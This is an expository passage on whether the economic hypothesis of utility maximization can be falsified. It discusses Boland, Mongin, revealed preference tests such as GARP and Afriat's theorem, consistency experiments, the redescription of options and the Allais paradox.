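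Boland's wording allows both readings of his premise. It could mean that Carla maximizes the same thing in all her choices, in which case some sets of choices would refute it. It could also mean that each of her choices maximizes something, which may differ from one choice to the next, and then no set of choices would refute it.

Simon thought that evidence could refute a claim that something exists if the thing was theoretical, like the constant k, but not if it was observable, like a unicorn. Mongin replies that this can't be the whole explanation, since the reversed theory is also about k and is nearly empty. His own explanation relies on the distinction in logic between first-order statements, which are about "all" or "some" individual things, such as metals, and second-order statements, which are also about "all" or "some" functions or properties. "For every consumer there is a function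 V" is second-order, and a logician can translate it by giving the function a name. Let U(c, x) stand for the utility of bundle x to consumer c. The translation is that for every consumer c and every pair of bundles x and y, U(c, x) is at least as great as U(c, y) exactly when c regards x as at least as good as y. Without "there is", the statement is purely universal, so evidence can contradict it.

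A restricted version of Watkins's thesis therefore survives: all-and-some statements with an unlimited range may still be irrefutable if they are first-order. This version covers the claim about melting points but not the one about utility functions. Mongin supports it with examples but does not claim to have proved it. He says a full answer would require more logical theory than his paper contains.

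Dasgupta and colleagues give a counterexample that needs no such theory. It is the statement that everyone who grew up outside a clinical environment was exposed as an infant to some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of twenty-five. This is an all-and-some statement, and they treat the classes of people and pollutants as infinite. Yet it is plainly false, because some people over twenty-five have hair. A critic doesn't have to test the pollutants, because any pollutant that fitted the description would have made those people bald.

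Pollutants are things rather than functions, so the example also shows that Mongin's restricted thesis needs a further limit. He allows for one by setting aside statements that add a testable condition, such as a melting point between 80 and 80.5 degrees. Both counterexamples work because a statement with an endless list of candidates can still be falsified if all the candidates share a consequence that an observer could find to be false. Every pollutant on the list implies baldness, and every utility function implies that strict preferences don't form a cycle. The possible melting points of a metal share no such consequence.

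Boylan and O'Gorman (1987) also criticized Boland's defense in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*. They still counted him among the most significant of those who had answered Simon, Leibenstein and the economists influenced by Hayek and Shackle.

### Always another maximand

Boland concedes part of this in a note to the 1992 book. He accepts that economists who complete the premise, for instance by requiring the function to be transitive, may end up with a refutable statement, but he maintains that the incomplete premise is still irrefutable. Mongin had anticipated this reply and argued that transitivity adds nothing to the premise, because maximizing makes no sense when preferences are circular. Mongin is right about preferences held at one time. But a person whose ranking changes every hour can maximize with every choice, even though the choices taken together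 fit no single function.

Boland later said that his 1981 paper was about how economists use the hypothesis. If a critic shows that one function violates the axioms, a defender can always assert that another function satisfies them. Boland wanted to know whether anyone could ever defeat this strategy, and he said it didn't matter whether the hypothesis is falsifiable as a statement.

Taken literally, the strategy fails against Mongin's example, because no utility function fits a strict cycle. The defender has to change some other assumption, perhaps by saying that the consumer's tastes changed between choices or that the options were not really the same each time. If the defender is always free to do this, the hypothesis can't be refuted, but the reason is immunization, the freedom to revise every other assumption, rather than the word "something."

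Suppose an economist says Carla maximizes her wealth, but she then burns a banknote. The economist says she did it to impress her friends, but she burns another when she is alone. The economist next suggests that she likes watching fires, but she turns down an invitation to a bonfire. All three explanations were testable, and all three failed. The economist can propose a fourth, and nothing Carla has done will contradict the claim that she maximizes something. But that claim has not helped the economist predict her behavior, and there is no reason to expect a fourth explanation to do better.

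Economists treated both Simon and Leibenstein this way. Some interpreted satisficing as a way to save the cost of gathering more information, which Boland himself observes turns it back into a kind of maximizing. The man selling his car would then be minimizing the cost of the sale. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that Louis De Alessi answered Leibenstein similarly. He wanted to explain slack within a broader neoclassical theory that included transaction costs and property rights.

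Popper accepted some rescues of this sort. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they supposed an unknown planet was pulling on it. As Ostapiuk recalls in *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics* (2024), Popper approved of this because astronomers could test the new assumption independently, by looking for the planet. He objected to assumptions that explain away a difficulty and can't be tested independently.

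Ostapiuk, of the Wroclaw University of Economics and Business, uses Popper's ideas to assess how neoclassical economists responded to behavioral economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the standard theory. When behavioral economists found that people give money to strangers in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum, neoclassical economists answered that the givers get utility from giving. When behavioral economists showed that people make mistakes in reasoning, neoclassical economists answered that people do the best they can with limited time, information and brainpower. If a drug user says he doesn't want to take drugs, neoclassical economists reply that the pleasure must have outweighed the later harm, or he would not have taken them. Ostapiuk jokes that on this view an alcoholic is irrational only if he wants vodka and buys apple juice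 by mistake.

Ostapiuk concludes that economists have stretched "utility" and "rationality" so far that nobody could falsify the claim that people maximize utility, and that economists now explain behavior after the fact instead of predicting it. He doesn't accuse them of mere evasion, since they broadened these concepts partly to solve problems within their own theory and then applied them to subjects such as crime.

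Some of Ostapiuk's examples are worse than others by Popper's standard. If an economist blames a mistake on lack of time, researchers can give people more time and see whether the mistake persists. But they can't check whether the drug user's pleasure outweighed the drawbacks if their only evidence is that he took the drug. Ostapiuk also calls the stretched concepts tautological, which Boland would dispute. The claim about the drug user is a tautology only if "outweighed" means "led him to take it." Otherwise it describes what he felt, and it may be false.

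Many readers took Boland to be defending the maximization hypothesis, and he says Simon often told him he was wrong. He replies that he argued only that the existing criticisms failed, not that the hypothesis was true. By his reasoning, its supporters can't prove it either. Economists who agree with Hutchison that scientific propositions must be open to refutation will count Boland's conclusion that the hypothesis can't be refuted against it. Boland doesn't, because he thinks every explanation depends on some assumption that nobody is testing at the time.

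That is true, but it doesn't show that maximization should be the protected assumption, and Boland leaves this as an open question of method. He acknowledges that economists who refuse to question maximization can't recognize a market that is failing to balance, since they would have to admit that someone in it was not maximizing. When they see people who want work and can't find it, they look for hidden costs that would make the situation an equilibrium, which Boland calls explaining away. "She must have liked the flame" is not an explanation by his standard, which requires economists to state in advance what form the person's utility function takes, so that the behavior can prove them wrong.

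Boland expects neoclassical economists to keep maximization until somebody produces a rival model, and then to ask which model fits the data better. His own work on testing suggests that this comparison could be inconclusive. He describes a 1981 study in which Bennett took well-known tests of post-Keynesian theories, from a rival school, and ran similar tests on models that contradicted those theories. The theories and the contradicting models all passed. Boland therefore proposes that a test should count as a refutation only if the theory's prediction fails and a statement that contradicts the theory passes.

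## What observed choices can rule out

Boland could always suggest something else for Carla to maximize because he did not require her to maximize the same thing in every choice. Economists who test the theory ask whether one fixed preference ordering could explain all of a person's choices, and two trips to a market can be enough to show that none could.

Suppose Ben buys only apples and pears, and the two prices switch from one week to the next.

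| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | What Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $5 | $4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | $4 | $5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

In the first week, Ben could have bought two apples and a pear for $4 and spent his last dollar on a third apple. He passed up that larger basket, so if he prefers more fruit to less, he must rank one apple and two pears above two apples and one pear. In the second week, he could have bought one apple and two pears for $4, with a dollar left for a third pear. By the same reasoning, he must rank two apples and one pear higher, but no ordering can place each basket above the other.

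If Ben had made the same purchases in the opposite weeks, the contradiction would disappear. Each time, he would have spent $4 on one basket while the other cost $5. Because he could not have bought the other basket for the same money, his purchases would not show which one he prefers.

### From pairs to cycles

Economists say that a shopper reveals a preference for the basket he buys over any other that would have cost no more. The revealed preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less. Ben's purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who buys one basket when he could have afforded a different one never buys the second when he could have afforded the first.

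The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it misses contradictions that involve three or more. Suppose the market also sells figs, and Ben spends $4 each week on two pieces of fruit.

| Week | Prices of an apple, a pear and a fig | What Ben buys for $4 | What he could have had for $3 | What would have cost $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2, $3 | Apple and fig | Apple and pear | Pear and fig |
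| 2 | $3, $1, $2 | Apple and pear | Pear and fig | Apple and fig |
| 3 | $2, $3, $1 | Pear and fig | Apple and fig | Apple and pear |

No two of these weeks conflict, so Ben satisfies the weak axiom. But over the three weeks he reveals that he prefers apple and fig to apple and pear, apple and pear to pear and fig, and pear and fig to apple and fig.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out preference cycles of any length. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it as a ban on any sequence of purchases in which the shopper reveals a preference for each basket over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first. One preference has to be strict, as in Mongin's example, because an indifferent shopper could otherwise produce the same cycle. GARP is more lenient than the weak axiom about indifference.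 If two baskets cost the same and prices don't change, Ben can buy one this week and the other next week without violating GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function and always wants a little more must satisfy GARP, because a cycle would require some basket to have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalizes it. GARP is therefore all that the theory implies about such a list.

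Afriat's method is to look for two numbers for each purchase. Let p_t be the prices in week t and x_t the basket that the shopper bought, so that p_t·x_t is what he spent. The number u_t is the utility of that basket. The number λ_t, which must be positive, is the marginal utility of income, or how much utility an extra dollar would have added that week. (This interpretation is due to Hal Varian, according to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019).) The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

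u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

The expression in brackets is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t in week t. Under the inequality, basket s can be better than basket t by at most the utility of that extra money. If basket s would have cost less, it must be worse, because otherwise the shopper should have bought it.

In Ben's original purchases of apples and pears, the basket he didn't buy cost a dollar less each week than the one he bought. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive. If he makes the purchases in the opposite weeks, the basket he doesn't buy costs a dollar more each week. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, and both hold when, for example, u₁ = u₂ = 4 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

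An economist can turn these numbers into a utility function by working out the right-hand side of the inequality for any basket x, once for each week, and taking the lowest result:

U(x) = the minimum over t of u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t).

With the numbers above, a basket's utility is the lower of its cost at the first week's prices and its cost at the second week's prices. Both of Ben's baskets have a utility of 4, and nothing he could have bought for $4 in either week has a higher utility, so each was a best choice. For longer lists, a computer can look for the numbers using linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities like these.

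The function that Afriat's method produces is continuous and strictly increasing. It is also concave, which means that an even mixture of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities. Economists often assume concavity, but *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) notes that this assumption adds no empirical content. If any ordering of a person who always wants a little more fits the purchases, a concave function fits them too. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Philip Reny found in 2015 that this is no longer so for infinitely long lists of purchases, but economists' data are always finite.

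### The shopper who doesn't care

Afriat's theorem covers only people who are never satiated, meaning that close to any basket there is another they would like better. Without this assumption, no list of purchases could refute utility maximization, because a person indifferent among all baskets could have made any of them. Dziewulski and colleagues conclude that utility maximization has no testable implications unless economists restrict preferences in some way. Ben's purchases contradicted each other only if we assume he would have liked the extra fruit.

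Boland was therefore partly right. Mongin's example against him included a strict preference, but a purchase alone never reveals one, since Ben may have liked the options equally. Economists infer the strict preference from the unspent dollar and the assumption that Ben had a use for it. Someone defending the hypothesis can reject that assumption and say that Ben doesn't care which fruit he gets or how much, and no purchase could prove them wrong. But a person who doesn't care is as likely to buy one basket as another, so this defense cannot explain what Ben buys.

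### Which part of a theory data can refute

*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2014) offers a general way to separate the refutable part of a theory from the rest. It defines a theory's empirical content as the "least restrictive observationally equivalent theory." To find it, an economist weakens the theory as far as possible without allowing any observations that the original excluded. Suppose the theory is that Carla maximizes a utility function, and an economist can observe her preferences between pairs of options. The economist can test whether her preferences are transitive but not whether a utility function exists. The empirical content is then the weaker theory that Carla has a preference ordering.

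Chambers and colleagues prove that the refutable part of a theory always amounts to a list of prohibitions, each excluding some finite combination of observations. Transitivity, for example, excludes certain combinations of three preferences, and GARP excludes certain cycles.

Boland was therefore right that nobody can test whether a utility function exists, but transitivity remains testable after that claim has gone.

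What a theory prohibits depends on what an economist can observe. Suppose an economist can record that Carla likes one option at least as much as another but cannot record that she doesn't. The statement "Carla likes every option at least as much as every other" would then be irrefutable, because failing to observe a preference is different from observing that there is none. Yet the statement is as universal as "all swans are white." Chambers and colleagues think Popper missed this when he treated universal statements as falsifiable. Similarly, a record of Ben's purchases without prices could not refute the claim that he maximizes utility, because nobody could tell what else he could have afforded.

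Two hypotheses can also rule out more together than separately. The hypothesis that Ben's choices follow one ordering doesn't exclude any list of purchases, because he may be indifferent among all baskets. The hypothesis that he always wants a little more doesn't exclude any either, because he may not choose what he wants. Together they exclude what he bought in the first example. Chambers and colleagues show that this can happen only if at least one of the hypotheses makes claims that data can't refute on their own. So even if a critic proves that the bare maximization hypothesis is unfalsifiable, it may still contribute to predictions that neither it nor the other assumptions would yield alone.

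Chambers and colleagues also apply their method to a theory that replaces the single ordering with a fixed number of selves within each person. Each self has its own strict ranking, and some rule, such as majority voting, combines the rankings. The rule must treat all options alike and compare two options only by how the selves rank those two. A person with three such selves can have cyclical preferences, which a maximizer can't. Yet data can refute every claim the theory makes, so economists can drop the assumption of one ordering without accepting a theory that fits everything.

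### How far a shopper is from consistent

Choices either pass or fail GARP, so a shopper who contradicts himself over one cent fails just like one who contradicts himself over half his income. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls it the most common measure of how close choices are to perfect rationality.

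To calculate the index, an economist picks a fraction e between 0 and 1 and counts a revealed preference only if the other basket would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less than that amount. When e is 1, this is the ordinary test. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, so contradictions disappear. The index is the highest value of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one.

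In the apples and pears example, Ben spent $5 each week and could have had the other basket for $4, which is 0.8 of what he spent. For any e above 0.8, both preferences are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, neither is strict, so he could be indifferent between the baskets and there is no violation. His index is therefore 0.8, which means some increasing utility function makes each of his baskets at least as good as anything he could have bought for $4 that week. By this measure, his inconsistency wasted up to 20 percent of his money.

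*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. Suppose Ben buys one basket when another costs exactly the same, and later buys the other when the first is cheaper. His purchases violate GARP, but if e is even slightly below 1, the comparison at equal cost no longer counts and the violation disappears.

Houtman and Maks proposed measuring inconsistency by finding the largest group of choices that are consistent with one another, which in Ben's case is one out of two. Echenique, Lee and Shum instead calculated how much a trader could earn from a shopper's inconsistency. If the prices kept switching and fruit never went bad, a trader could buy each basket for $4 in the week when Ben didn't want it and sell it to him for $5 in the week when he did. The trader would earn $2 from each pair of weeks.

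With any such measure, the claim that "people come close to maximizing utility" is falsifiable only if economists say in advance how close, because every list of purchases passes if e is low enough. Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95, but nothing in the theory singles out that number.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

A person can also pass because the test was too easy. Suppose Ben has $5 one week and $10 the next, and prices stay the same. In the second week he can afford everything he could afford in the first. If he spends all his money each time, he couldn't have afforded the second week's basket in the first week. He can reveal a preference for the second basket over the first, but never the reverse, so his choices are consistent whatever he buys. A violation is possible only when budgets cross, so that each allows something the other doesn't.

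In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding a test is. An economist simulates shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets, and the proportion who violate GARP is the power of the test. Ben has $5 to spend each week, and his two budget lines cross at five-thirds of each fruit. He violates GARP only if he chooses a point on the more expensive fruit's side of the crossing both times. Those points make up a third of each line, so a random shopper has a one in nine chance of violating GARP. Ben's failure counts against him as a maximizer, but passing would have been very weak evidence in his favor, since eight out of nine random shoppers would pass too.

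Afriat's test can become easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though adding budgets usually makes it harder. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) considers shoppers who divide their money at random among a very large number of goods and finds that hardly any fail the test, because random spending on so many goods averages out. Suppose that between two weeks half of all prices double and the other half fall by half. A basket that spreads the money evenly would cost about 25 percent more at the other week's prices, because the average of 2 and ½ is 1¼. Neither week's basket is then affordable in the other week, so the shopper doesn't reveal a preference between them. The result matters for research like *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which uses supermarket scanner data as well as experiments. Supermarkets sell thousands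 of products, so passing the test there may be very little evidence that a shopper maximizes utility.

### Becker's random shoppers

Bronars took his random shopper from a 1962 article by Gary Becker, "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory." Becker asked whether people have to be rational for demand for a good to fall when its price rises. As Peck (2004) explains, Becker considered shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before and shoppers who choose at random. He found that people do not have to be rational for demand to fall in this way.

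Suppose a shopper has $100 and picks a point on her budget line at random, with every division of the money between apples and other goods equally likely. On average she spends $50 on apples, which buys 50 apples when they cost $1 each and 25 when they cost $2. Part of the fall occurs because the higher price makes her poorer. But if someone gives her another $50, so that she can still afford 50 apples and $50 worth of other goods, she spends an average of $75 on apples and buys 37.5, which is still fewer than before. Demand falls because the higher price removes some of the baskets with many apples from her budget, even though she never weighs one good against another.

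Downward-sloping demand is therefore weak evidence that people maximize utility, since random shoppers also buy less on average when the price rises. Buying more at a higher price can count against the theory, as the earlier example of the bread shopper showed. Average purchases can also hide inconsistent choices. Someone who always spent half her money on apples would maximize a utility function, and she would buy exactly what Becker's random shoppers buy on average. An economist who looked only at the average purchases of a large crowd of random shoppers would therefore see choices consistent with utility maximization, even if every shopper violated GARP.

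Becker meant to defend Chicago school economics against critics who said that people don't make decisions as the theory describes. He could answer that markets would behave as economists predicted anyway. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) instead concludes that if an assumption makes no difference to the predictions, economists have no reason to keep it and should not rely on it for other purposes, such as judging from people's purchases how well off they are. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* likewise argues that Becker's model gives only weak support to the claim that people behave as if they were maximizing.

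Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, describes a different objection from the economist Israel Kirzner. Kirzner thought Becker had not eliminated rationality, partly because Becker's shoppers still took market prices as given. This raises a fair question about where the prices come from, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the random shopper once she has a price and a budget.

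The critics are right that the slope of market demand doesn't require maximizing, but the assumption still matters for individual behavior. Random shoppers and maximizers choose differently as individuals, and a GARP test can distinguish them if enough budget lines cross. Becker's model of random shoppers also weakens Popper's argument that nearly all rival models share the rationality principle, because it is a rival model without that principle.

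### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test of this kind on 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions online. In each round, the computer drew a random budget line, and the participant chose how to divide points along it between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely. A line might allow 100 points in blue, 50 in red, or some combination, which made red points twice as expensive as blue ones. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the participant 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account.

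The budget lines crossed often enough to make this a demanding test. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and all of them violated GARP.

| | Dutch participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Proportion with an index above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |
| Proportion with no violations | 22.8% | 0% |

For 77 percent of participants, the experiment refuted the hypothesis that a person's choices fit one ordering exactly and that the person prefers more points to fewer. Varian's threshold of 0.95 is more lenient, but 55 percent still failed to exceed it. Most participants were nevertheless far more consistent than random choosers, and on average about 22 of a person's 25 choices were consistent with one another. Dziewulski and colleagues report that violations of GARP are very common in empirical studies, so the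 Dutch panel is not unusual. An earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley produced a higher average index, 0.954, even though each participant faced 50 budgets.

Participants under 35 had an average consistency index of 0.920, compared with 0.843 for those aged 65 and over, and people with more education or income scored higher. Choi and colleagues also found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average. This estimate controls for income, education, occupation and family structure, and it changed little when they added past income and attitudes to risk. They interpret it as evidence that the index measures an ability to make good decisions. The association suggests that the scores reflect more than how people handle an unfamiliar computer task, though it does not prove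 that consistency makes people richer.

Choi and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of poor decisions, not as evidence against the theory. This is close to Popper's idea of using completely rational behavior as a zero point. Used this way, utility maximization is a standard for judging choices, and people who fall short of it don't refute it. But economists can't also claim that the theory correctly describes these people, because the same scores show that, taken literally, it is false of most of them.

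Consistency is also a very undemanding standard. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the budget line, gets a perfect score of 1, because she could be maximizing the number of blue points. When blue points are the expensive ones, she may be giving up an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50. Only 29 participants chose almost exactly this way, but many others made smaller mistakes of the same sort. To detect them, Choi and colleagues assumed that the colors shouldn't matter, since the two accounts were equally likely to pay. They added a mirror image of each person's choices, with blue and red swapped, and tested all 50 together. This extra assumption about what people care about made the theory easier to refute, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

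Some violations may be slips. Choi and colleagues treated choices within one point of each other as identical, to allow for an unsteady hand on the mouse. They also simulated people who try to maximize a particular utility function but make random errors, with errors less likely the more utility they lose. Such a model can come much closer to real behavior than perfect maximizing or pure chance. It is also harder to refute, because it gives every point on the budget line some chance of being chosen. No finite set of choices strictly contradicts it, so economists can reject it only by judging the observed choices too improbable under it.

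Choi and colleagues also mention that a person's preferences may have depended on something unobserved that changed between rounds, such as the result she had come to regard as normal. Her choices could then violate GARP even though she maximized utility every time, because she cared about more than the points in the two accounts.

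## Redescribing the options

A shopper who fails a revealed preference test has contradicted himself only if he faced the same options each time. If Ben likes extra fruit, no preference ordering fits his two purchases of apples and pears. But suppose the apples were bruised in the first week. Then "two apples and a pear" was a different option each week, and Ben's preferences could have stayed the same. Redescription means describing the options in finer detail, so that the two choices no longer involve the same options.

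Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a diner who, offered beef stew or rice salad, takes the stew in cold weather and the salad in hot weather. To an observer who doesn't know the weather, he seems to choose differently from the same two options, and no ordering of stew and salad fits his choices unless he is indifferent between them. An observer who knows the temperature can count each dish in the cold and the same dish in the heat as separate options, making four instead of two. The diner's choices then fit any ordering that ranks stew above salad in the cold and below it in the heat.

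Dasgupta and colleagues borrow their other example from the economist Amartya Sen. A party guest takes an apple whenever the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears. When it holds several oranges but only one apple, he takes an orange. He has chosen an apple over an orange and an orange over an apple, which violates the weak axiom. But taking the only apple would look rude. If "one of several apples" and "the last apple" are different options, both choices fit a ranking that puts one of several apples first, an orange second and the last apple third.

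Sen used such cases to argue that rational choice involves more than formal consistency. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that the list of available options, or menu, can change what it means to take one of them. For the guest, the menu determines what good manners require. In another of Sen's examples, it conveys information. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She could still have had the tea, but she learned something about the host from the offer.

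### Two assumptions in every test

Dasgupta and colleagues build a general argument from these examples. To refute the maximization hypothesis, a critic has to pick a person, identify the sets of options that the person chooses from, observe some of the choices and show that no ordering fits them. A single violation of the weak axiom rules out every ordering, so the last step is possible, although Boland thought it wasn't. Dasgupta and colleagues think the real obstacle is identifying the options.

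Any option has countless features, such as the weather, the number of apples left, the color of the tray and the day of the week. A person cares about some of these and ignores the rest, and an observer can't tell which from his choices. The observer therefore has to assume some description of the options, and every test of the hypothesis also tests that assumption. If the choices violate the weak axiom, the person may be inconsistent, the observer may have misdescribed the options, or both.

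There are infinitely many possible descriptions, so the observer can never exclude the possibility that another one would remove the violation. In fact, including the date and time always removes it, because then no option appears twice and any record of choices fits some ordering. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that data from an environment the observer doesn't control can't by itself refute the hypothesis.

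Such data can't verify the hypothesis either. An observer who treats "the last apple" and "one of several apples" as different options will find the guest's choices consistent. But if the guest never noticed how many apples there were, that consistency doesn't reflect his preferences.

Dasgupta and colleagues allow that an observer could refute the hypothesis, but only if she controlled every conceivable feature of the environment and knew that she did. They doubt that anyone could carry out such an experiment, or even describe it coherently. A laboratory experiment can remove the influence of the weather and the other guests, but the subject still has to make one choice after another, and someone who has just eaten an apple may want something else.

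Caldwell's point about changing tastes and information assumes that an observer can at least catch someone violating the weak axiom, which Dasgupta and colleagues deny. Caldwell could say that the diner's tastes change with the weather, but on their account the diner may have one unchanging ranking of dishes that the observer has wrongly treated as the same.

The diner's choices can't settle which account is right, because anyone can redescribe a change in his tastes as a change in his options. Instead of saying that he has gone off stew, we can say that he ranks stew below salad when he is in a salad mood. Dasgupta and colleagues count a change of taste against the hypothesis, but if descriptions of options may include moods, no one has to accept that a taste has changed.

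### When people choose strategies

An observer can also correctly describe what a person picks and still go wrong, because the person doesn't rank the things he picks. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a game. Suppose Ben chooses a column of this table, Carla chooses a row at the same time, and each wants the highest possible payoff. Ben's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Carla's strategy | Ben plays a | Ben plays b | Ben plays c | Ben plays d |
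|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12 | 9, 4 | 6, 6 | 16, 7 |
| B | 11, 12 | 12, 5 | 15, 2 | 12, 3 |
| C | 9, 10 | 7, 1 | 4, 3 | 8, 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If Ben can play a, b or c, the only equilibrium without randomizing is a against A. Ben gets 10, and would get less from b or c. If d replaces c, a against A is no longer an equilibrium, because d would give Ben 16 against A. The only equilibrium without randomizing is now b against B, where Ben gets 12 and would get no more from a or d. It was not an equilibrium before, because c would have given him 15 against B.

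Ben therefore picks a when he could have had b, and b when he could have had a. This violates the weak axiom, although he maximized his payoff both times. He ranks outcomes, and the outcome of a strategy depends on what Carla does. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that game theorists almost never require a player's strategy choices to fit an ordering. Redescribing Ben's options as outcomes is less suspicious than most redescriptions, because the payoffs were part of the game before he chose. But an observer who saw only his moves still couldn't tell him from someone who chose inconsistently.

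### Which differences count

Physicists also test several assumptions at once, and Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what. Mongin writes in *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory* that the error can lie in the theory, in the further assumptions used to derive the prediction, or in the record of what happened. Duhem thought scientists could still reach a sound verdict over time, as the arguments came to favor one conclusion. Mongin applies this to experiments on choices between gambles and concludes that, over several decades, they did refute the standard theory. If he is right, the argument of Dasgupta and colleagues rules out a conclusive refutation by a single test, but not a well-supported refutation over time.

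Observers can check some redescriptions independently. If the weather explains the diner's choices, he should order stew on the next cold day. If manners explain the guest's choices, he may well take the only apple when nobody is watching. But these checks assume a limit on redescription. A cold Monday differs from a cold Thursday in countless ways, and the prediction for Thursday follows only if the diner regards stew on the two days as the same option. Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without any constraints, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints."

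In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only when the difference "makes it rational to have a preference" for one over the other. The distinctions drawn by the diner and the guest meet this constraint, since people have good reason to want hot food in cold weather and to avoid seeming rude. The day of the week normally gives nobody a reason to prefer one apple to another, so an observer can't use it to excuse an inconsistency.

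Broome's example of a harder case is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle. He might reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying at home when he could have climbed a mountain, because only the second makes him look like a coward. If it is reasonable to mind that, staying at home counts as two options and he ranks all four consistently, but otherwise the cycle remains.

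An economist therefore can't say whether Maurice is consistent until she has decided what a reasonable person may care about. Two economists who disagree about cowardice will draw opposite conclusions from the same choices. Choi and colleagues made a similar judgment in their Dutch experiment when they assumed that the colors of the two accounts shouldn't matter, though few people would dispute that one.

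Broome thinks that nobody who wants to condemn cycles can avoid such judgments. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he discusses followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If every single preference is permissible, Maurice may prefer one way of staying at home to the other, and then his preferences no longer form a cycle. The same reasoning would remove any other cycle. To keep the ban on cycles, moderate Humeans would have to say that some differences are no reason for a preference, which is the kind of judgment they wanted to avoid.

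Broome's limit also counts some inconsistent preferences as consistent. The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason for a choice need not be the reason the person had. If Maurice never thought about cowardice, his preferences are inconsistent even if somebody else could hold them for a good reason. One alternative is to separate outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available principle, though they recognize that it is hard to apply. An observer can ask the guest whether he minds taking the last apple, but in more complicated cases people may not understand the theorist's distinction. Where asking is impractical, Baccelli and Mongin let the theorist attribute whatever preference would make the choice rational, if the reason is obvious enough. The theorist therefore still has to judge which preferences are reasonable.

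### Allais's paradox and regret

In 1953 the French economist Allais described two choices that are now the best-known test case for redescription. They concern expected utility theory, which extends maximization to gambles. Under this theory, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the gamble with the highest total, so the sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. In a common version of Allais's example, the person draws one of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

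| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais recommended P1 over Q1, because P1 guarantees a fortune. But he recommended Q2 over P2, because both will probably pay nothing and Q2 might pay five times as much. No utilities can justify both choices. The gambles in each pair pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so those balls cancel out. If P1 is better than Q1, then

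0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0),

and if Q2 is better than P2, the left side has to be smaller than the right.

The choices fit a preference ordering, since a person can rank P1 above Q1 and Q2 above P2 without a cycle. They contradict only the extra assumption that people rank gambles by expected utility. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was writing about "the rational man" and not "the real man." If Allais was right, economists can't dismiss these choices as mistakes, and anyone who regards expected utility theory as a standard of rationality needs another way to deal with them.

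One way is to include regret in the description of the outcome. Someone who takes Q1 and draws ball 11 has thrown away a certain 100 million, whereas someone who takes Q2 and draws it can tell himself that he would probably have got nothing anyway. A defender of the theory can relabel the outcome of ball 11 as "0 with regret" in Q1 and "0 without regret" in Q2. The two zeros can then have different utilities, and Allais's choices no longer contradict the theory. Howard Raiffa had already complained about this flexibility in 1968, writing that "no longer is zero the same as zero."

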